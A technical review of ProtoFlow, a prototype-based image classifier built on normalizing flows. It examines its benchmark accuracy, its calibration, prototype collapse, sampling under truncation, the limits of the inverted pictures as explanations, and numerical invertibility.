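Of the networks compared with ProtoFlow on CIFAR-10, KMEx scored 85.3 per cent, ProtoPNet 84.9, FLINT 84.7 and ProtoVAE 84.6. FLINT learns a dictionary of attributes instead of comparing images with training examples. The KMEx and ProtoPNet figures come from the 2023 experiments of Gautam and colleagues, who used a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet for both. ProtoFlow's encoder was also pretrained on ImageNet, but only to model the images, without labels. Pretraining therefore doesn't explain why ProtoFlow beat KMEx and ProtoPNet.

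Gautam and colleagues reported ProtoVAE's 84.6 per cent in 2022, using a small encoder with only four convolutional layers. An ordinary classifier with the same encoder scored 83.9 per cent. ProtoPNet scored 67.8 per cent with that encoder, 17 points less than with the pretrained ResNet34, so changing the encoder can change a score by far more than the gaps in this comparison.

The plain ResNet34 in the 2023 experiments scored 85.6 per cent, and KMEx, which reuses its encoder, scored close to that. ProtoFlow's lead of about six points is therefore mainly evidence that its encoder and training suited CIFAR-10 better. ProtoFlow trained for 150 passes through the data, compared with 30 for the ResNet34, and averaged each prediction over five altered copies of the photograph.

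Invertibility seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on images this small. *Invertible Monotone Operators for Normalizing Flows* (2022) reports accuracies of 92.5 and 93.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 for two large invertible networks trained only to classify. ProtoFlow is within two percentage points of the better one, although it also has to describe the images and classify through prototypes.

ProtoFlow, however, needs much more computation than KMEx. On an older graphics processor, KMEx trained on CIFAR-10 in about ten minutes and classified an image in 0.007 seconds, while ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE each took about an hour and three quarters to train. ProtoFlow trained on up to four newer processors. With 100 draws of noise for each of the five copies, one prediction can take 500 passes through the flow. Accuracy and the other scores levelled off at about 25 draws, so using 25 would cut the number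 of passes to a quarter.

### Small pictures of birds

On CUB, ProtoFlow classified 50.58 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 76.42 per cent for a ProtoPNet that Carmichael and colleagues trained with the published code and a ResNet-34. The correct species was among ProtoFlow's five most probable for 77.46 per cent of the birds, compared with 91.78 per cent for ProtoPNet. Both networks had ten prototypes per species and used photographs cropped to the bird, but ProtoFlow's photographs were 64 × 64 pixels and ProtoPNet's were 224 × 224.

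ProtoPNet therefore received 12 times as many pixels. A region that covers 5 per cent of the picture, about the size of a bird's head, has about 2,500 pixels at the higher resolution and 205 at the lower, where an eye stripe that distinguishes two warblers could disappear. A ProtoPNet trained on 64 × 64 photographs would have shown how much of the 26-point gap comes from the difference in resolution, but the comparison does not include one.

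The encoders also differ. ProtoPNet normally starts from a pretrained encoder, which has learned from labels which details distinguish one object from another, but Carmichael and colleagues do not state whether their ResNet-34 was pretrained. ProtoFlow's encoder learned to model ImageNet pictures and then CUB's training photographs before it saw any bird species labels.

Overfitting probably contributes as well. A 64 × 64 photograph has 12,288 colour values, so each prototype needs at least 24,576 adjustable numbers for its mean and variances. The model must learn almost 250,000 numbers for the ten prototypes of a species from about 30 photographs. Carmichael and colleagues struggled to avoid a gap between training and test results on Flowers-102 and Oxford-IIIT Pet, even with dropout and altered copies of the images. They recommend higher resolution and stronger alterations.

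### What it costs to model the images

ProtoFlow is the most accurate flow-based classifier in the CIFAR-10 comparison, but it is neither the best nor the worst at modelling the images. It scores 3.95 bits per dimension, almost one bit worse than the 2.98 reached by DenseFlow, the flow it is based on, which was not trained to classify. The difference is about 3,000 bits per photograph. Fetaya and colleagues' classifier modelled the images better than ProtoFlow, at 3.53 bits per dimension, but its accuracy was only 84.0 per cent.

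On Flowers-102, 13.5 bits per dimension is worse than the eight bits that raw pixel values take up. The inverted prototypes for flowers are therefore doubtful as pictures of what flowers look like, even though the inversion is exact.

A short experiment on CIFAR-10 shows how the parts of the training objective compete. Carmichael and colleagues trained eight versions for 11 passes each and tested them without averaging. Four are shown here.

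| Terms added to the classification loss | Accuracy (%) | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.72 | 34.17 |
| Likelihood | 61.70 | 6.62 |
| Likelihood and diversity | 64.48 | 9.15 |
| Likelihood, diversity and consistency | 59.66 | 8.62 |

The version trained only to classify was ten percentage points more accurate than the full version, but it was useless as a model of images. Full training might narrow this gap, since the final network reached 91.54 per cent accuracy.

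ProtoFlow is also overconfident. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between the probability a classifier gives its answers and how often those answers are right. ProtoFlow's was 0.083 on CIFAR-10, 0.292 on CIFAR-100 and 0.459 on Oxford-IIIT Pet. If the gap on Oxford-IIIT Pet comes from overconfidence, ProtoFlow gave its answers an average probability of about 99 per cent, though only 54 per cent were right. Densities over thousands of numbers typically produce such extreme probabilities.

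Carmichael and colleagues call these errors relatively low. Their table lists much larger values for IB-INN, the earlier flow-based classifier, including a maximum calibration error of 13.9 on CIFAR-10. But a gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so IB-INN's figures are probably percentages. If so, the expected calibration error of the IB-INN variant that also models images is 0.0054, about a fifteenth of ProtoFlow's.

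### Clear means and noisy samples

The inverse lets a viewer see any point in latent space as an image. Carmichael and colleagues used it to compare ProtoFlow on CIFAR-10 with and without the consistency term, which rewards high density for altered copies of a photograph.

With the term, the inverted means looked fairly clear, but random samples from the same prototypes looked like noise. Without it, the means were blurred and uninformative, but the samples looked like real photographs of their class and varied in sensible ways. Which version looks better therefore depends on whether a viewer sees only the means or only the samples.

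The mean and the samples can differ this much because samples typically lie far from the mean. If the code has 3,072 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical sample is about 55 units from the mean, and 95 per cent of samples are within 1.4 units of that distance. This is true even though the density is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher at the mean than at a typical sample.

This explains why the two pictures can differ, but not why the consistency term reversed which one looked good. Carmichael and colleagues first suspected that the term had changed the prototypes' variances, but they found no significant difference in the variances' overall size. They then found that the codes of real images lay significantly closer to the nearest mean without the consistency term, which they suggest is why samples from that version look more real.

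If the spreads are similar, samples from the two versions lie at similar distances from their means. In the version with the consistency term, the codes of photographs have moved farther out, so its samples fall in a region where such codes are rare. But distance can't fully explain the noise, because moving these samples closer to the mean, and so even farther from the photographs' codes, makes them look cleaner. Direction probably matters too, since the Gaussian varies every number independently, whereas the codes of real photographs may vary in more coordinated ways. Changing thousands of numbers independently can easily produce noise in the decoded image.

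Carmichael and colleagues conclude that a single point can be a misleading picture of a prototype. Their experiment supports this well, because if the network had displayed each prototype's nearest training photograph, as KMEx does, both versions would have shown sharp pictures and nobody would have noticed that one had prototypes full of noise.

### What truncation leaves out

To get presentable samples from the version with the consistency term, the team truncated the Gaussians, excluding codes beyond a set distance from the mean. Tighter limits gave cleaner but less varied images, and the samples in the main figure use a limit of one.

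A single draw from a normal distribution falls within one standard deviation of the mean 68 per cent of the time. If this limit applies to each number in the code separately, all 3,072 must satisfy it at once, which has a probability of 0.683³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁵⁰⁹. The truncated samples thus come from a region that the prototype itself would almost never produce. They show that the neighbourhood of the mean decodes to something recognisable, but they do not show the noise in the region that holds nearly all of the prototype's probability.

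The effect of truncation also varied between datasets, training methods and even prototypes of the same network. As the team loosened the limit, pictures from Oxford-IIIT Pet became noisy much sooner than those from CIFAR-100. Pictures made with the same limit therefore don't represent all prototypes equally well. Carmichael and colleagues suggest using truncation as a test instead, by fixing the limit, drawing samples and checking whether that neighbourhood contains anything meaningful. This seems a better use of truncation than improving the display. A row of samples at increasing limits would let viewers see where the noise begins.

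### Ten prototypes, of which one does the work

Carmichael and colleagues used a diversity score to measure how evenly ProtoFlow uses its prototypes. They assign every image to its most likely prototype and calculate

diversity = entropy of the assignments / log(number of prototypes).

The score is 1 if the images are spread evenly over all prototypes and 0 if they all go to one. A robustness score is the share of images whose most likely prototype stays the same after the team adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The scores probably belong to these datasets, in the same order as the team's pruning results.

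| Dataset | Robustness | Diversity | Diversity with one prototype per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.995 | 0.606 | 0.589 or 0.500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.879 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.950 | 0.666 | 0.667 |

The last column is the score calculated by assuming that every class is equally common and uses only one of its prototypes. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 100 prototypes, this is log 10 / log 100, or 0.500. MNIST has two values because one of the team's figures shows five prototypes per digit, while the general setting is ten.

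The almost exact match on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suggests that nearly all images of a class go to just one of its ten prototypes. Carmichael and colleagues describe the scores as far from ideal and infer that some prototypes are redundant. The calculation suggests the stronger conclusion that the mixture has in practice shrunk to one Gaussian per class.

Training alone may cause this. Each image updates a prototype in proportion to that prototype's share of the class's density, and with thousands of dimensions the closest prototype has practically all of it. Images therefore barely update a prototype that is slightly farther from them than another. The diversity term still pushes that prototype away from the others, but doesn't give it any images to represent.

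The robustness score is also less informative than it seems, because when each class has only one active prototype, keeping the same prototype is nearly the same as keeping the same predicted class.

Pruning removes the prototypes with the lowest weights, and its results fit this picture.

| Dataset | Prototypes removed (%) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.0 | 99.39 | 96.26 |
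| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 91.54 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.9 | 69.80 | 69.63 |

Removing 89.9 per cent of CIFAR-100's 1,000 prototypes left 101, about one per class, and lowered accuracy by only 0.17 points. This gave a viewer about a tenth as many pictures to study. On MNIST, however, pruning raised errors from 61 to 374 in 10,000 and bits per dimension from 0.535 to 1.13. The model was evidently still using some of the removed prototypes despite their low weights.

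### An exact picture is not a full explanation

Carmichael and colleagues call the inverted pictures faithful, which is justified in the sense that the flow alone determines each picture. But a classification depends on how a code compares with several prototypes, and the picture of one prototype does not show which of its features determined the result.

Suppose that two classes have one prototype each, with means μ_A and μ_B and the same variance σ² for every number. The difference between their log-densities at a code z is then

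(μ_A − μ_B) · z / σ² + constant.

Only the position of the code z along the line between the two means affects the classification. The code can also change in 3,071 other directions that don't affect the classification, but all of them contribute to the inverted picture. The viewer sees a bird with its background, lighting and pose, and cannot tell which of these affect the classification.

The difference that determines the classification may even be too small to see. If the two means differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 3,072 numbers, the random variation within a prototype would be ten times as large as the difference between the prototypes in any one number. The classifier would still assign 99.7 per cent of samples to the correct prototype, because the small differences add up.

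The pictures also need a lot of interpretation. Carmichael and colleagues describe the inverted means of a bird and a car prototype as "bird/car-adjacent". For the bird, they separated a bird-like figure from the background and chose CIFAR-10 photographs that seemed to match it. A viewer who did not know the class might have seen a different figure or none. The team also decoded points on straight lines between the codes of two photographs. The resulting pictures changed smoothly and kept the overall structure of objects, but those near the boundary between classes had few details that identified either class.

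Carmichael and colleagues claim "Measurably improved prototype interpretability" on their conference poster, but all their measurements are computed, and they ran no study with people. Such a study could test whether people can predict ProtoFlow's decision from its prototypes, and whether samples help them more than means do. Earlier studies of part prototypes give reason for caution because people found many prototypes clear but rejected most of the matches.

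### High density for noise

A flow could in principle warn a user that an image resembles nothing it has learned, because such an image should have a low density under every prototype. ProtoFlow's relevance ordering test, which starts from pure noise and gradually restores a photograph's pixels, casts doubt on this. The noise already had a high density, and restoring pixels at random initially lowered it. Restoring them in the order of ProtoFlow's heat map raised the density much faster than restoring them at random, so the map did identify influential parts.

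Like the heat map, the test used the density of the code and left out the determinant. Noise could therefore score well if the flow encodes it close to a mean, even if its density as an image is low. Either way, a high density under the bird prototype does not establish that an image looks like a bird.

Numerical errors can make such densities even less reliable. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, showed that a mathematically invertible flow can fail to be invertible when run on a computer. If ten successive coupling layers each multiply a number by 0.1, the inverse multiplies it by ten billion, and a rounding error of 0.00000001 becomes an error of 100.

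The team used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to encode images and decode them again. CIFAR-10 photographs came back almost perfectly. With unfamiliar images, the inverse produced infinite or undefined values for 24.9 per cent of scenes from Places, 37.0 per cent of textures, 38.9 per cent of images from TinyImageNet and every image of uniform noise. It worked on all the house numbers in SVHN, although they were also unfamiliar to the model.

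Behrmann and colleagues note that others, including Nalisnick and colleagues and Fetaya and colleagues, had used flow likelihoods to detect unfamiliar images. Where the inverse fails, the formula for these likelihoods no longer applies, so their values have no clear meaning. Residual Flow, which limits how much each layer can stretch or squeeze its input, remained invertible on every dataset but reconstructed CIFAR-10 photographs less precisely than Glow.

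Training only to classify makes the problem worse. An invertible classifier with ordinary coupling layers reached 89.07 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its inverse failed completely. Adding the likelihood to the training objective with a small weight repaired the inverse and gave 89.71 per cent accuracy. The likelihood helps because its determinant term penalises squeezing.

ProtoFlow also trains with a likelihood term and uses the same kind of coupling layer, so its inverse is probably stable near its training images. These features do not ensure stability throughout latent space. Behrmann and colleagues found undefined pixels even in samples from a flow trained on likelihood alone, and a prototype's mean or samples can lie far from any training code. Researchers can check an inverted prototype for instability by encoding the picture again, using the DenseFlow noise saved from decoding,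 and measuring how far the new code is from the original.

### Do larger flows remove the limit?

DenseFlow limits ProtoFlow to images of 64 × 64 pixels, but newer flows can handle larger ones. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 because diffusion models and transformers were succeeding, and a team at Apple revived it with TarFlow.

TarFlow, introduced in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024), cuts an image into patches and processes them in sequence. *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) gives the central step as

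z_n = (x_n − μ(x_<n)) / σ(x_<n),

where x_n is a patch, x_<n stands for all the patches before it, and a transformer predicts μ and σ from those earlier patches. If the transformer predicts 4 with a spread of 0.5 for a value that is actually 5, the code is 2. The inverse computes 2 × 0.5 + 4 and recovers 5. It needs the earlier patches to do so, which means that it has to restore the patches one after another, while encoding can process them all at once. TarFlow stacks several such blocks and reverses the order of the patches between them.

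TarFlow's original tests included ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 pixels, so a prototype network based on it could use photographs with four times as many pixels as ProtoFlow's and still invert prototypes directly to pixels. But TarFlow also adds a little random noise to its training images, which *The Coupling Within* credits with greatly improving how well the model generalises. As a result, the exact inverse of a code is a slightly noisy picture. *Flowing Backwards* (2025) describes the denoising step that cleans it up. Because this step would alter a prototype's picture after inversion, an exact display would have to show the noisy version.

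Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built STARFlow from TarFlow's blocks. It has 3.8 billion parameters and generates high-resolution images from text. They report image quality close to that of the best diffusion models and call STARFlow the first successful flow at this scale and resolution. STARFlow is a latent flow, so it models the codes of an autoencoder instead of the pixels. Its inverse gives one of those codes exactly, but a decoder then has to turn that code into an image. A prototype network built on STARFlow would gain resolution but lose the exact map to pixels that distinguishes ProtoFlow from Li and colleagues' decoder network.

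More pixels also make each prototype larger. At 224 × 224, the resolution ProtoPNet uses, each prototype's mean and variances take more than 300,000 numbers, so 2,000 prototypes for CUB would take about 600 million. Estimating that many numbers would worsen the shortage of training photographs unless the prototypes shared variances or described only part of the code.

A flow can also explain a classification without prototypes. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) describes a classifier for 256 × 256 galaxy images that uses an invertible flow to produce counterfactuals, altered versions of an image that the classifier would put in a different class. Comparing a counterfactual with the original image shows a change that is sufficient to alter the decision, which an inverted prototype does not show. The classifier's training penalizes reconstruction errors,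 which would be unnecessary if the map between pixels and codes were exact, so its pictures probably also depend on an approximate decoder.
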